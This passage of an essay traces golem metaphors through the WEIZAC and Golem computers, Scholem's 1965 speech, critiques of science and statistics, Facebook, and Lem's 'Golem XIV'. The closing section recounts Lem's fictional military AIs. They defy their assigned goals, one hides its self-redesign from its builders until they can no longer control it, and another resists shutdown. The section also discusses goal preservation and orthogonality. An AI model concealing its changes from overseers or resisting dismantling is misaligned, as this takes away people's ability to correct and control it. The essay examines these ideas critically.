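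Pekeris used WEIZAC for problems that were impractical to solve by hand. No exact formula gives the energy of a helium atom, which has two electrons, so he built an approximate solution out of many simple functions and looked for the combination with the lowest energy. The calculation used 1,000-by-1,000 matrices and gave the energy to about ten significant figures. He and two colleagues also calculated how the whole Earth should vibrate after a large earthquake, and four laboratories detected such vibrations after the 1960 earthquakes in Chile. The Israeli army used the machine for intelligence work and weapons studies.

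The institute switched WEIZAC off in late 1963 and used a donated American computer, a CDC 1604, until the replacement was ready. The engineers based the new machine, the Golem, on a design from the University of Illinois and used transistors on printed circuits instead of WEIZAC's 2,000 vacuum tubes. On the day the Golem went into use, the news agency JTA reported that it cost $800,000 and could calculate to 19 decimal places at the same speed as the Illinois computer, which calculated to 13.

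Each decimal digit takes about 3.3 binary digits, so a number with 19 places needs about 63 binary digits, compared with 43 for 13 places. The extra digits matter because a computer has to round its results, and over millions of steps the rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless. JTA gave the example of plotting ocean tides and currents, which the Golem could do but a more expensive American machine could not.

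Three scientists who later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry used the Golem in their early work at the institute. Ada Yonath used it to model the structure of collagen, a protein found in skin and bone. Arieh Warshel and Michael Levitt, working under Shneior Lifson, developed a program that calculates the energy of a molecule and the forces acting on it as it folds into different shapes.

JTA also mentioned plans for a "Super Golem" that would solve problems too hard for the first one, such as forecasting the next day's weather. The institute built a cheaper duplicate of the Golem and began designing a new machine, Golem B (Golem Bet in Hebrew), but the engineers ran into difficulties. They finished the design only in 1974 and had the machine fully working in 1976. By then the institute had a computing centre with IBM equipment, and it stopped building its own computers.

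### Where the name came from

According to the usual story, told by the National Library of Israel, Scholem heard that the new computer was finished and suggested the name Golem Aleph. Pekeris agreed, on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name. Scholem did so on 17 June 1965. The magazine *Commentary* printed the speech in January 1966, so Lilla must be mistaken in dating it to 1969 in *Ignorance and Bliss*. Scholem's German version, *Der Golem von Prag und der Golem von Rehovot*, followed in 1970.

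When the computer got its name is less clear. On 30 December 1963, almost eighteen months before the speech, the newspaper *Maariv* ran a headline about preparations in Rehovot for the presentation of "Golem B". JTA was also using the nickname "Golem" by the day the machine went into use. Its report mentions an American computer bought "last year", presumably the CDC 1604. That would date the report to 1964, but Corry and Leviathan say the Golem started work in 1965.

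The story about Scholem could still be true. The National Library says the machine was completed in 1963, so he could have suggested the name that year and explained it in public much later. Newspaper readers would have known the name by the time he gave the speech.

The "B" in the headline is odder, since the engineers had not yet begun to design what became Golem B. Itamar Even-Zohar, a scholar at Tel Aviv University, offers a possible explanation in *3.1345 Golems (68)* (Fraade, Hardison and colleagues, 1990), a set of messages from an academic mailing list. He recalls that when computers became known in Israel in the 1950s, people called them "the golem", meaning that they had no brains. He thinks the joke was probably a retort to "electronic brain", the usual Hebrew term for a computer before the present word, *machshev*, was adopted.

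According to the National Library of Israel, WEIZAC was the country's only working computer for six years, so "the golem" would have meant WEIZAC in the late 1950s. If the nickname stuck, people might well have called its replacement the second golem. This is a guess that depends on one man's memory more than thirty years later, but if it is right, Scholem gave a learned meaning to a name that had started as an insult.

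The golem of the insult is nearly the opposite of the golem in most stories. Even-Zohar also remembers a childhood song in which someone tells a golem to take a hammer and go to work instead of standing idle. This kind of golem is harmless, but it does nothing until someone gives it an order. Arthur Samuel had said much the same about computers in his 1960 reply to Wiener.

### Scholem's comparisons

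Scholem (1897–1982) was born in Germany and founded the modern academic study of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. He was the first professor of Jewish mysticism at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gershom Scholem*, by the 1960s he was also a public intellectual in Israel, the United States and Germany. Few people knew the medieval sources better, but at Rehovot he told the popular legend, beginning "Once upon a time there was a great rabbi in Prague."

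In Lilla's retelling, the speech follows the familiar story in which Rabbi Loew forgets to take the paper with God's name out of the golem's mouth before the Sabbath, but here the golem also grows to a giant size as it rages through the ghetto. Rabbi Loew's golem does not grow in the 1834 and 1847 versions, but Elijah of Chelm's golem does grow in the story about him. Scholem either combined the two stories or followed someone who had, and he used the growth in one of his jokes.

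Scholem began by comparing the Prague golem, brought to life by a combination of the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, with the computer, which works with only two symbols, zero and one. "I daresay the old Kabbalists would have been glad to learn of this simplification," he said, and called it progress. Five binary digits have 32 combinations, enough to give each Hebrew letter its own code, and eight have 256, enough for the 231 pairs of letters in *Sefer Yetzirah*. Aviezri Fraenkel, a mathematician at the institute, was already planning to put Hebrew text into a computer on a large scale. The Responsa Project, which he launched in 1963, made centuries of rabbis' legal rulings searchable.

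In both the old and new systems, a few symbols combined according to rules can produce an enormous variety of results. But the Kabbalists believed their letters had power because God had made the world with them, so no others would do. A computer's zero and one could be replaced by any other pair of symbols, since they are just names for two states that a circuit can tell apart.

Scholem next compared the golem's source of energy, the name of God, with the computer's, electricity. Even-Zohar, in his 1990 message, instead compares the paper with software, and jokes that Rabbi Loew invented software long before von Neumann. Scholem's comparison fits the story he told, in which the paper starts and stops the golem but doesn't determine what it does. Even-Zohar's would suit Kohn's novel better, since the golem there behaves differently with its weekday paper and its Sabbath paper.

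Scholem admitted that the computer, unlike the golem, did not have a human shape. He said that "external beauty has been denied to him" and hoped people would learn in time what spiritual beauties it had inside. Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, writes that artificial beings in stories stopped needing a human form in the second half of the twentieth century. Her example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a film released three years after Scholem's speech.

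Scholem then joked about size. The golem grew when it went wrong, whereas he expected computers to shrink as engineers improved them. Pekeris had made a similar prediction at a conference at the institute in 1964, when he adapted the biblical prophecy that every man will sit under his vine and his fig tree, adding that each would "enjoy the brightness of his private electronic computer". Both men were right about the computers that people own, though the largest AI systems now run on computers that fill buildings.

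Scholem last compared the two golems' ability to correct mistakes. He doubted that the golem of Prague could do this, but the computer seemed able "in some ways" to learn and improve itself, and he congratulated the modern Kabbalists on doing better than the old ones. This was a generous description of the computer at Rehovot, which was best known for numerical calculations using methods that people had chosen. Samuel's checkers program had shown that a computer could improve with practice, but this ability came from the program, so the same computer would not learn while running a tide calculation.

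Wiener had worried that a learning machine might get better at the wrong thing, but Scholem treated learning simply as an advantage the new golem had over the old one. He may just have been polite, since he was speaking at the machine's dedication and his hosts had built it.

### "Don't destroy the world"

Scholem ended with a mock grievance. He said he had complained all his life that the Weizmann Institute had not raised the money for his long-proposed "Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic". It had preferred applied mathematics "and its sinister possibilities" to his "more direct magical approach", he said, and had not realized what choosing Pekeris over him would lead to. He resigned himself to this and told the golem and its creator: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world. Shalom." The Hebrew word means both "peace" and "goodbye".

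Most of the humour comes from treating demonology as the safe choice and mathematics as the dangerous one. Scholem makes his plea to the computer in the role of a magician who has lost the job to a rival and is giving parting advice. Lilla calls the speech charming, as does a reviewer of *The Messianic Idea in Judaism and Other Essays on Jewish Spirituality*, the 1971 collection in which Scholem reprinted it.

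Still, the phrase about sinister possibilities had some serious basis in 1965. Von Neumann and Robert Oppenheimer, who had both sat on the committee that advised Pekeris, had helped to build the atomic bomb, and WEIZAC itself had done military work. Scholem addressed his plea to both the golem and its creator, which fits the legend he had just told, where the damage starts with a rabbi's forgetfulness. But he didn't explain how a computer might destroy the world.

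Recent readers have taken the ending more seriously. The National Library of Israel calls Scholem's request "timeless" and warns that the computer might otherwise come to a violent end like the golem's. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?* praises Scholem's foresight in naming the computer and links the golem to the alignment problem. It describes a golem that carries out orders without common sense, and asks whether people will be able to correct AI systems in time or turn them off.

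That gives Scholem too much credit. The golem in his story doesn't misunderstand an order, and the rabbi can turn it off once he reaches it. The author's question about correcting mistakes is the closest to the speech, and on that point Scholem was more hopeful about the computer than about the golem. He deserves credit for seeing, while computers were still mostly calculating machines, that people would want to compare them with the golem, but the worry about literal orders comes from Wiener.

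### The descendants of Rabbi Loew

Several AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had grown up with a family tradition that they were descended from Rabbi Loew, according to Sherry Turkle, who studied the culture of computing there. One of them, Joel Moses, told her that other well-known scientists had believed the same about themselves. Morgan Tamplin quotes Turkle's account, a footnote in *The Second Self* (1984), in *3.1340 Robots and Golems (50)* (Tamplin, Miller and Boyarin, 1990).

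| Scientist | Supposed ancestor | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Moses | Rabbi Loew | Family tradition, according to Turkle |
| Gerald Sussman | Rabbi Loew | Family tradition, according to Turkle |
| Marvin Minsky | Rabbi Loew | Family tradition, according to Turkle |
| John von Neumann | Rabbi Loew | Moses, according to Turkle |
| Norbert Wiener | Rabbi Loew | Moses, according to Turkle |
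| Norbert Wiener | Maimonides, the medieval philosopher | Wiener's own family, according to Collet |

Swarajya's *The Golem and Artificial Intelligence* gives a fuller version of Moses's story, in which his grandfather took him aside at his bar mitzvah and told him about his ancestor. Swarajya calls the story apocryphal and says a graduate student heard it at MIT's AI laboratories in the 1970s.

Tamplin asked the mailing list whether anyone had confirmed the claims or whether computer science was just "appropriating" a mythology. For Moses, Sussman and Minsky, the evidence is that their families said so. Their descent from Rabbi Loew isn't implausible. He was born about four hundred years before Minsky, or roughly thirteen generations, and a family tree has 8,192 places for ancestors that far back. The Jewish communities of central Europe were small, so many people alive today may descend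 from him, most without knowing it. A family could have remembered him as a famous rabbi since his lifetime, but it must have added the golem later, after the legend appeared.

The claim about Wiener is the weakest. Drawing on Wiener's autobiography, Collet describes how he learned at fifteen that he was Jewish, which his parents had hidden from him. He overheard one of his teachers talking to his father about the family's famous ancestor, who was Maimonides, not Loew. His father confirmed the rumour existed but doubted it was true. Collet adds that Wiener later liked to present himself as a *spiritual* descendant of Rabbi Loew. She cites no source for this, and Wiener doesn't do so in *God and Golem, Inc.*, but such a remark could easily have turned into a claim of real descent by the time it reached Moses.

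In his autobiography, Wiener compared his father to the sculptor Pygmalion and himself to Galatea, the statue that came to life. His father had taken him out of school at seven to teach him at home and later claimed the credit for his success. Collet thinks the golem would have been an equally good comparison, and that it may not have occurred to Wiener because his parents had cut him off from Jewish tradition.

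## Science, statistical models and Facebook as golems

Wiener and Scholem compared the golem with machines, while the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch compared it with science as a whole in their short 1993 book *The Golem: What Everyone Should Know about Science*. Their golem is strong and willing but "a little daft", which is close to the everyday Hebrew sense of the word, a dolt. The evolutionary anthropologist Richard McElreath later used the image for statistical models, and Gábor Ambrus, who works on theology and culture in Prague, used it for Facebook. These golems do harm without rebelling, because they are powerful and don't understand what they are doing.

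### Collins and Pinch on science

Collins and Pinch thought that people saw science as either all good, a knight fighting superstition, or all bad, a juggernaut that produces weapons and nuclear accidents. They proposed replacing both images with the golem. *The Golem at Large* (1998), their sequel about technology, reprints their original description. The golem follows orders, protects its makers and grows a little stronger every day, but it doesn't know its own strength and may destroy them by accident. Like many modern golems, this one combines elements from different periods of the legend.

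The 1993 book recounts seven scientific disputes, including those over cold fusion, Pasteur's rejection of spontaneous generation, and the chemical transfer of memory. One chapter covers two experiments that, in the usual account, proved Einstein's theory of relativity. In 1887 Michelson and Morley compared the speed of light in different directions and found no difference. During a 1919 eclipse, Eddington and his colleagues measured how far the Sun bends starlight.

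Labinger's *Review of "The Golem"* explains that neither result was as clear as the usual account suggests. Michelson and Morley could not strictly rule out other reasons for finding no difference, and a later experimenter did find one, for which he won a prize in 1925. Some of the eclipse measurements fitted Einstein's prediction and others fitted Newton's, and the astronomers ignored the second group because they judged it poorer in quality. Collins and Pinch conclude that physicists accepted relativity by agreeing to agree, not because a decisive experiment forced them to.

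Their more general argument is the "experimenter's regress", which they introduce in a chapter on gravitational waves. Suppose physicists build a new kind of detector to find out whether such waves are strong enough to measure. They can trust the detector if it gives the right result, but they don't know what the right result is until they have a detector they can trust. If one laboratory reports waves and another doesn't, each can blame the other's equipment, and the results alone won't show who is right.

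Labinger, a chemist at Caltech, replies that people can often judge an experiment without knowing the right answer. A detector's failure to find a signal means nothing if nobody plugged it in, and he thinks some mistakes in cold fusion research were nearly as bad. He adds that later results left even Collins and Pinch in no doubt about relativity, so better experiments seem to have settled that disagreement. A reader complained in a letter to E&S, a Caltech magazine, that Labinger had made the book seem more extreme than it is. But Collins and Pinch wrote that scientists at the research front can't settle their disagreements through better experiments or clearer thinking.

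The physicist David Mermin (1996), in *What's Wrong with this Sustaining Myth?*, objected to how Collins and Pinch chose their evidence. In his view, they follow one thread of a tapestry, find that it is thin in places, and neglect the other threads that hold the picture together. Many weak clues can make a conclusion almost certain. Suppose, for example, that ten independent experiments each give a result that is twice as likely if a theory is true as if it is false. No single result would convince a sceptic, but together they favour the theory by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. This multiplication fails if the experiments share a flaw, which may well happen when the scientists all expect the same answer, so Collins and Pinch's interest in how scientists reach agreement is still relevant.

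In a later exchange of letters, Collins, Pinch and Mermin (1997) moved somewhat closer to agreement. Collins and Pinch said that they did not want to undermine scientific findings, and that they set aside a theory's truth only as a matter of method, because explaining its success by its truth would be circular. They also argued that scientists can combine the same evidence in different ways, so a historian still has to explain why they chose one. Mermin answered that scientists usually struggle to find even one convincing way, and that he knew of no comparable rival to special relativity in the 1930s. He accepted the method but thought that *The Golem* presented it as a description of science itself. His criticism seems fair, because the book's conclusions are so sweeping.

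Labinger also thought Collins and Pinch had picked the wrong legendary figure. A golem has less than human intelligence, so the comparison suggests that science blunders about and never learns from experience. In his view, the case studies show only that science isn't Superman. Collins and Pinch themselves say that technology becomes more reliable with experience and that nobody now disputes how a voltmeter works, so the golem makes science look worse than they think it is.

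The image suits some of the cases in their second book better. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews fired 159 American Patriot missiles at 47 Iraqi Scuds. The first reports claimed that every Patriot attack had succeeded. As US government agencies looked more carefully, the reported success rate fell to 60 per cent, then to 25 per cent "with confidence" and 9 per cent "with complete confidence". The last two figures include only the kills investigators could be sure of, so they are not estimates of how many Scuds the Patriots destroyed. The Patriot may also have helped to keep Israel out of the war even if it hit almost nothing, so the same evidence could count as a failure or a success depending on what the missile was for.

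### McElreath on statistical models

The difference between a correct result and an answer to the right question is central to McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking* (2015), whose first chapter is "The Golem of Prague". In a note to the second edition, McElreath says he took the golem metaphor from Collins and Pinch. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had described statistical models as robots, and McElreath finds the golem less precise and more monstrous.

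McElreath's golem comes to life through the word *emet*, has no free will and does exactly what its maker tells it. Rabbi Loew has to destroy it after its clumsiness causes innocent deaths. Rosenberg's golem never kills anyone, so McElreath presumably had a later retelling in mind. He argues that scientists also make golems whenever they run a statistical procedure, even a simple one such as a *t*-test, which compares two averages. Such a golem "just knows its own procedure, nothing else," he writes, so it carries out the same calculation every time, whether or not it suits the problem.

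Introductory statistics courses often give students a flowchart that leads them through a few questions to a test. McElreath thinks this works in familiar settings but fails in new research. His example is Fisher's exact test, a method for tables of counts that strictly applies only in very narrow circumstances. He says he has read hundreds of uses of it in journals and that, apart from Fisher's own, none was appropriate.

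Even a suitable test may not settle the scientist's question. Since the 1960s, biologists have argued over whether most genetic change comes from natural selection or from chance ("neutral" evolution). One neutral model predicts that the frequencies of gene variants will follow a power law, with many rare variants and a few common ones. But a model in which selection favours different variants at different times predicts the same pattern, so finding a power law doesn't show that evolution is neutral. Nor does its absence show that selection matters, because other neutral models predict other patterns. McElreath recommends comparing several models and looking for a measurement for which they predict different results, such as how the frequencies change over time.

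### A correct calculation with a misleading answer

People often mislead themselves with a correct model by overlooking a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In an invented example, a school records the tutoring hours and exam scores of six pupils to find out whether tutoring helps.

| Pupil | At the start of the year | Hours of tutoring a week | Exam score |
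|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ahead | 0 | 70 |
| B | Ahead | 1 | 72 |
| C | Ahead | 2 | 74 |
| D | Behind | 4 | 50 |
| E | Behind | 5 | 52 |
| F | Behind | 6 | 54 |

A simple linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest total squared error. The averages are 3 hours and 62 points. To get the slope, the program multiplies each pupil's distance from the average hours by the same pupil's distance from the average score, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared distances in hours:

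slope = (−24 − 20 − 12 − 12 − 20 − 24) ÷ (9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 9) = −112 ÷ 28 = −4

score = 74 − 4 × hours

The arithmetic is right, and the line accounts for about 73 per cent of the variation in scores. A head teacher might conclude that each hour of tutoring costs a pupil four points, and cancel the lessons. But the school gave the most tutoring to the pupils who had started behind. If the regression also includes a variable for this, equal to 1 for pupils who started behind and 0 for the others, the result is:

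score = 70 + 2 × hours − 28 × behind

This equation fits all six pupils exactly. Among pupils with the same starting position, each extra hour goes with two *more* points. The first equation still gives the best straight-line prediction of one of these pupils' scores if you know only the hours, but the head teacher wanted to know what tutoring does. The first calculation couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the program never received the pupils' starting positions. Even the second equation measures the effect of tutoring only if the pupils who got more of it didn't differ in some other way, such as motivation.

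McElreath's own example uses data from the fifty US states. The *Statistical Rethinking* lecture slides on confounding introduce it with the question of whether Waffle House, a chain of diners, causes divorce. States with more Waffle Houses per person tend to have higher divorce rates, but the chain started in the South, where divorce is more common for other reasons.

McElreath warns in the chapter *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* that adding every available variable isn't safe either. Suppose a committee funds research proposals that score well on newsworthiness and trustworthiness combined. A funded proposal that is weak on one must be strong on the other, so the newsworthy funded proposals will tend to be less trustworthy, even if the two qualities are unrelated among all proposals. A regression that includes funding as a variable can produce the same false pattern. Someone has to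 choose the variables using knowledge of how the data came about, which the regression can't supply.

### Ambrus on Facebook

Unlike a statistical model in a textbook, which has to be run by someone, Facebook runs all the time and collects data on its users. *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook* (Ambrus, 2020) begins with two scandals. In one, a researcher collected data from 50 million profiles through an app and passed them without authorisation to Cambridge Analytica, a political marketing firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In the other, Russians used fake groups and inflammatory posts to interfere in the American election and the British referendum on the European Union.

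Facebook defended itself as merely a platform on which other people acted. In his book *Zucked* (2019), Roger McNamee, an early adviser to Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, instead blamed the ambition of Zuckerberg and his inner circle. Ambrus points out that both sides treat Facebook as a tool and disagree only about who is using it. He thinks this view is often useful but incomplete, because people can lose control of something even if they made it and know how it works.

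Ambrus calls the golem ambiguous because it is both human and "subhuman", without being a mixture of the two. It does human work, but it is mute, obeys blindly and can't stop its master from switching it off. In the Prague story, the golem is human enough to need a Sabbath rest, but when the rabbi forgets to give it one, it responds with automatic destruction that nobody intends, including the golem. Ambrus argues that servant work sharpened this contrast, and he thinks this explains why the golem became dangerous. The old stories don't clearly support him. In Arnold's letter the golem simply grows, and in Weisel's tale the rabbi forgets a piece of paper.

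Facebook's subhuman part is its algorithms, which do what the company programs them to do. As they gather data and predict behaviour, they acquire what Ambrus considers a human side, because they seem to know what people want, sometimes better than the people themselves. He describes the result as a spiral. For instance, when managers add code to prevent fraud, they gain some control but have more to look after, and the site becomes richer and more attractive. Users do something similar when they adjust their feeds. Ambrus expects that even Facebook's owners won't be able to resist joining in, and that the system may record their attempts to stay outside it.

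Part of this is plausible, since new rules in a complicated system often create new things to supervise. But Ambrus doesn't give an example of Facebook's managers losing control in this way. In both of the scandals he discusses, people used the site for their own purposes. His remark that posts which provoke fear or anger spread faster than positive ones is better evidence. A system built to hold people's attention may spread frightening posts even though nobody at the company wants frightened users. This is an example of the literal-mindedness Wiener described, and it doesn't depend on the system having a human side.

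### Who is to blame

Collins and Pinch take the golem's growing strength and its stupidity from the legend, but they refuse to blame the golem. They write that the mistakes of science "are our mistakes". They object to crediting science when a rocket reaches the Moon but blaming human organisation when a space shuttle explodes. They argue that science is a human skill too, so people who credit it for successes should also blame it for failures. This is reasonable, but it fits the metaphor poorly, because Rabbi Loew and his golem are separate beings, whereas science consists largely of what scientists do.

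McElreath compares statistical tests to golems, which obey instructions exactly. A test can't detect that someone has misapplied it, so the responsibility has to lie with people. But he writes of most users that "it's not their fault," because their courses taught them to choose tests from a chart without explaining the models behind them. The blame then falls mainly on the way universities teach statistics.

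Ambrus uses the version of the story in which the obedient servant runs wild on the Sabbath. He is willing to suppose that Zuckerberg resembles the well-meaning Rabbi Loew, since good intentions would not have prevented the trouble. He still holds Facebook's leaders responsible for what they built, and assigns some blame to users with harmful aims. But if he is right about the spiral, the owners have a harder task than the rabbi, who only had to pull a piece of paper from the golem's mouth.

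## Stanisław Lem's Golem XIV: the machine that outgrows its task

Well before Collins and Pinch wrote about their daft golem, the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) imagined a highly intelligent one. His Golem XIV is a military supercomputer that understands so much more than its makers that it loses interest in the job they built it for.

The opening part of *Golem XIV*, up to Golem's first lecture, appeared in 1973 in *Wielkość urojona*, a collection of introductions to books that don't exist. The complete work came out in Polish in 1981 and in English in the mid-1980s, when it was included in *Imaginary Magnitude*, Marc E. Heine's translation of the collection. *Golem XIV* is presented as a scholarly volume from 2047. Irving T. Creve, a scientist at MIT, writes an admiring foreword, and a retired general, Thomas B. Fuller II, answers him in an introduction. The rest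 consists of instructions for visitors, two lectures by Golem and an afterword by another scientist, Richard Popp.

### The Pentagon's philosophers

In Lem's invented history, an American general proposes in the 1980s that a single computer should direct the country's strategy in peace and war. Congress agrees, and a new board starts with a budget of $19 billion. The CIA hears nothing of a Soviet counterpart and takes this as proof that the Soviets are hiding one. Engineers can't directly design a machine that is intelligent enough, so after 2000 they let programs evolve at night inside a federal computer network, producing sixty-five generations in about ten years.

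The builders also want the machine to be loyal, so they build in obedience to the president and concern for the national interest as something like urges, rather than teaching it ethics as people learn it. They choose urges because a person can change his opinions but can't decide to lose his sex drive. Professor Eldon Patch warns that a computer may still cross an "axiological threshold", beyond which it questions every value its makers gave it. If it can't oppose an order directly, he says, it will find a way round. Officials ridicule him. In 2019 an institute in Illinois builds a computer of "unimpeachable morals", which passes every test designed to corrupt it, and a year later Golem I starts work at the White House. Golem stands for "General Operator, Long-range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling".

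| Machine | What happened |
|---|---|
| Golem VI | Beat a staff of West Point's best graduates in the war games of 2020 |
| Golem XII | Refused to work with a general after assessing his IQ, then insulted three members of a Senate commission |
| Golem XIII | Failed at the factory with a "schizophrenic defect" |
| Golem XIV | Declared that it had no interest in American supremacy, even under threat of dismantling |
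| Honest Annie (short for "annihilator") | Stopped answering anyone after nine months of education |
| Supermaster | Told Congress that universal disarmament was the best guarantee of peace, whereupon a general tried to attack it |

The project costs $276 billion and gives the country what Creve calls "a set of luminal philosophers" (the machines compute with light). Investigators suspect sabotage, but a court accepts that the machines' behaviour was the inevitable result of their evolution. An expert witness testifies that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave", almost exactly what Wiener had written in 1960. The Pentagon lends Golem XIV and Honest Annie to MIT in perpetuity, and Golem holds seminars there. Six years later it tells its audience that it is thinking of leaving, and eventually it does. A review on Lem.pl calls this an "inexplicable departure from the human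 world".

General Fuller's introduction makes the events look less innocent. Golem took over its own construction and told nobody until its builders could no longer control it. When a congressional committee asked about this, Golem replied that Daedalus hadn't informed King Minos about the properties of feathers and wax either. Creve thinks that trying to enslave Golem was much worse than Golem's deception. Fuller answers that builders who didn't try to keep control would have been "irresponsible madmen". Lem doesn't resolve their disagreement.

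### The lecture on evolution

In its first lecture, Golem argues that people have been as disobedient to their maker as Golem has been to its own. Their maker is evolution, which preserves only the genetic code while bodies die. So Golem's first law is that "the meaning of the transmitter is the transmission", meaning that a body matters only as a way of passing on the code. The second law is that species come from "a mistaken mistake". If the first simple organisms had copied their code perfectly, evolution would have stopped with them, and life on Earth would still be something like an amoeba.

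The third law is that "the construction is less perfect than what constructs". Algae make living matter directly from sunlight, whereas an eagle eats mice, which eat plants. Golem explains that the earliest organisms were so small that they had to work with single molecules and particles of light, where sloppy design was fatal. As bodies grew, anything that could reproduce survived natural selection, so evolution produced hearts, bones and lungs, which work as crude pumps, levers and bellows.

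This is the least convincing of the three laws. Plants store only a few per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, so photosynthesis is far from the flawless engineering that Golem admires, and an eagle can do many things that an alga can't. But the rest of the lecture depends mainly on the first law. In Golem's account, the brain began as an overseer for bodies that had become too complicated for the code to manage. Animals inherit instructions for what they must do. Humans lost many of these and had to work out for themselves what to do, so they created cultures, whose rules held as long as people believed that gods or spirits had made them. Eventually the brain became clever enough to have its own plans, and Golem expects people to take control of the code within a century.

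After that, humans will have to choose. They can accept knowledge from a higher intelligence, but they won't understand it and will be like children who never grow up. Or they can rebuild their minds so thoroughly that they stop being human. If they refuse both, they will stagnate, knowing what they have turned down. Golem thinks they will go forward and give up their humanity gradually enough not to mourn it very much.

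On Lem.pl, Lem explains that many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man are his own, expressed with more pathos, but that he doesn't share its opinion that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant.

### Zones of silence

The second lecture, numbered XLIII, is about minds above the human level. Golem describes itself as an intelligence but not a person. It can adopt a personality to talk to people, much as it adopts a preacher's style because they respond to it, but it thinks a permanent personality would confine its mind to a narrow set of concerns. In Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, Lem says he came to believe while writing the lecture that a brain can be separated from a personality. Golem's argument for this is that in animals the instinct for self-preservation came first and intelligence developed later to serve it, so engineers could build the intelligence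 without the instinct.

Golem asks its listeners to imagine a human brain inflating like a balloon. Its IQ rises to 200, 300, 400, and then it stops working, because it is too large to function in the old way and hasn't yet been reorganised in a new one. Golem calls this gap a "zone of silence". Evolution can't cross it, because a paralysed animal would die before it had descendants. A machine that redesigns itself might cross it and emerge with a different kind of mind, but it would then face another zone, and Golem doesn't know how many there are.

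Golem crossed the first zone by dividing itself into two parts, one of which rebuilt the other. It kept a program to revive it if the attempt failed, but later realised that the program couldn't have worked. Golem XIII took another route, rose higher and got stuck, which its manufacturer mistook for schizophrenia. Honest Annie is one zone further up. No mind can be sure beforehand that it will survive a crossing, because planning one safely takes the greater intelligence that it would gain only by crossing.

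Golem compares this with Gödel's theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. This is only an analogy, because the theorem is about proofs and doesn't show that intelligence comes in layers. Golem admits that it can't explain why there should be layers. The more modest claim, that a mind can't fully predict a cleverer one, is easier to accept. *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* (Owczarek, 2019) treats Golem as an example of the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control.

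### The legend in reverse

Creve's foreword explains the name Golem only as an acronym, but Lem reverses much of the legend. The golem of legend is mute, which shows that it is less than human, whereas Golem XIV lectures at MIT, where a newcomer may speak at his first session only if Golem has addressed him. It thinks hundreds of thousands of times faster than its listeners and has to simplify everything for them. Creve compares this to a trained elephant taking care not to hurt people while playing. The foreword also describes Golem as moody. Marginal Revolution's *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?* (2026) quotes a passage in which it is courteous on some days and impossible to reach on others.

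Honest Annie is as mute as Rabbi Loew's servant, but for the opposite reason. Golem says that a mind vastly superior to another can no longer make the other understand anything that matters, and so tends to fall silent. But to outsiders, Annie looked so much like a broken machine that the FBI prepared to investigate her builders.

The machines are also harder to turn off than the golem of legend, which can be stopped by erasing a letter. When someone at the Pentagon sends soldiers to dismantle Golem and Annie, the guards won't let them in. Annie keeps working even after her electricity is cut off, because she has found a way to release energy by thinking. The closest older story is that of Elijah of Chelm's growing golem, but in Lem's story only the mind outgrows its maker, and it doesn't crush anyone.

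Golem tells its audience that people secretly looked forward to a titanic struggle with the machine and won't get one. They could smash the machine, Golem says, and "it will not even defend itself". Creve argues that humanity is in no danger of a takeover because Golem has no interest in power, but this doesn't follow. People who clear a forest for a road usually have nothing against the beetles, and an indifferent machine could do similar damage if it needed land or energy. Lem avoids the problem by giving his machines very modest needs. MIT pays for Golem's electricity, and Annie makes her own power. Golem's indifference to its own survival is also doubtful, since it hid its transformation from people who might have stopped it and took a rescue program into the zone of silence.

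### Does a more intelligent machine drop its purpose?

Four machines in the book abandon or defy their military role, and the court calls this inevitable. If Lem's characters are right, nobody can build a very intelligent mind for a fixed purpose, because it will eventually examine the purpose and lose interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) argues the opposite. Its *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore devote itself to calculating digits of pi or making paperclips, and it would understand that people found this pointless but not care.

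The main argument for the thesis is that knowing more about the world doesn't by itself determine what to want. A better chess program finds better moves, but its goal is still checkmate. Some philosophers reply that a mind that really understood what was good would be drawn to it, so great intelligence would rule out some goals. Bostrom can answer that such a mind might understand perfectly well what people call good and still not want to bring it about.

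Lem's machines are more convincing when they abandon a goal that depends on a belief. Golem says that cultures lost their absolute authority once people discovered that they had invented the rules themselves. Supermaster may be a similar case. When it recommends disarmament, it rejects the generals' idea of how to achieve peace but not the goal itself, and Bostrom would also expect a more intelligent machine to change its mind about means. But understanding where a desire comes from doesn't always remove it. For example, people who learn why evolution gave them a taste for sugar generally keep eating it.

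Golem XIV is consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows for a vast intelligence that cares only about satisfying its curiosity. But it conflicts with his argument that an intelligent agent will usually try to keep its final goals. A machine that wants American supremacy can foresee that it would do less to achieve it if it came to prefer philosophy, so it has a reason to prevent that change. By this argument, a better strategist should be more resistant to changing its goals. The zones of silence suggest one way this could fail, since a machine that can't predict what it will become might lose its goal while trying to keep it.

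Golem's own account of evolution supplies a simpler explanation for the failures. Evolution gave animals hunger, pain and sexual desire, which usually led them to pass on their genes, but it didn't give them that goal. Golem points out that humans have learned to satisfy these feelings without serving their biological function. Contraception is the obvious example. Most people who use it never had a wish to spread their genes, so they haven't outgrown one. The Pentagon's engineers deliberately copied evolution's method when they built in loyalty as an urge. The urge they produced may have looked like loyalty in Golem VI but led to different behavior in a machine with more choices. If so, Golem XIV failed to acquire its assigned goal in the first place, rather than acquiring it and later abandoning it.

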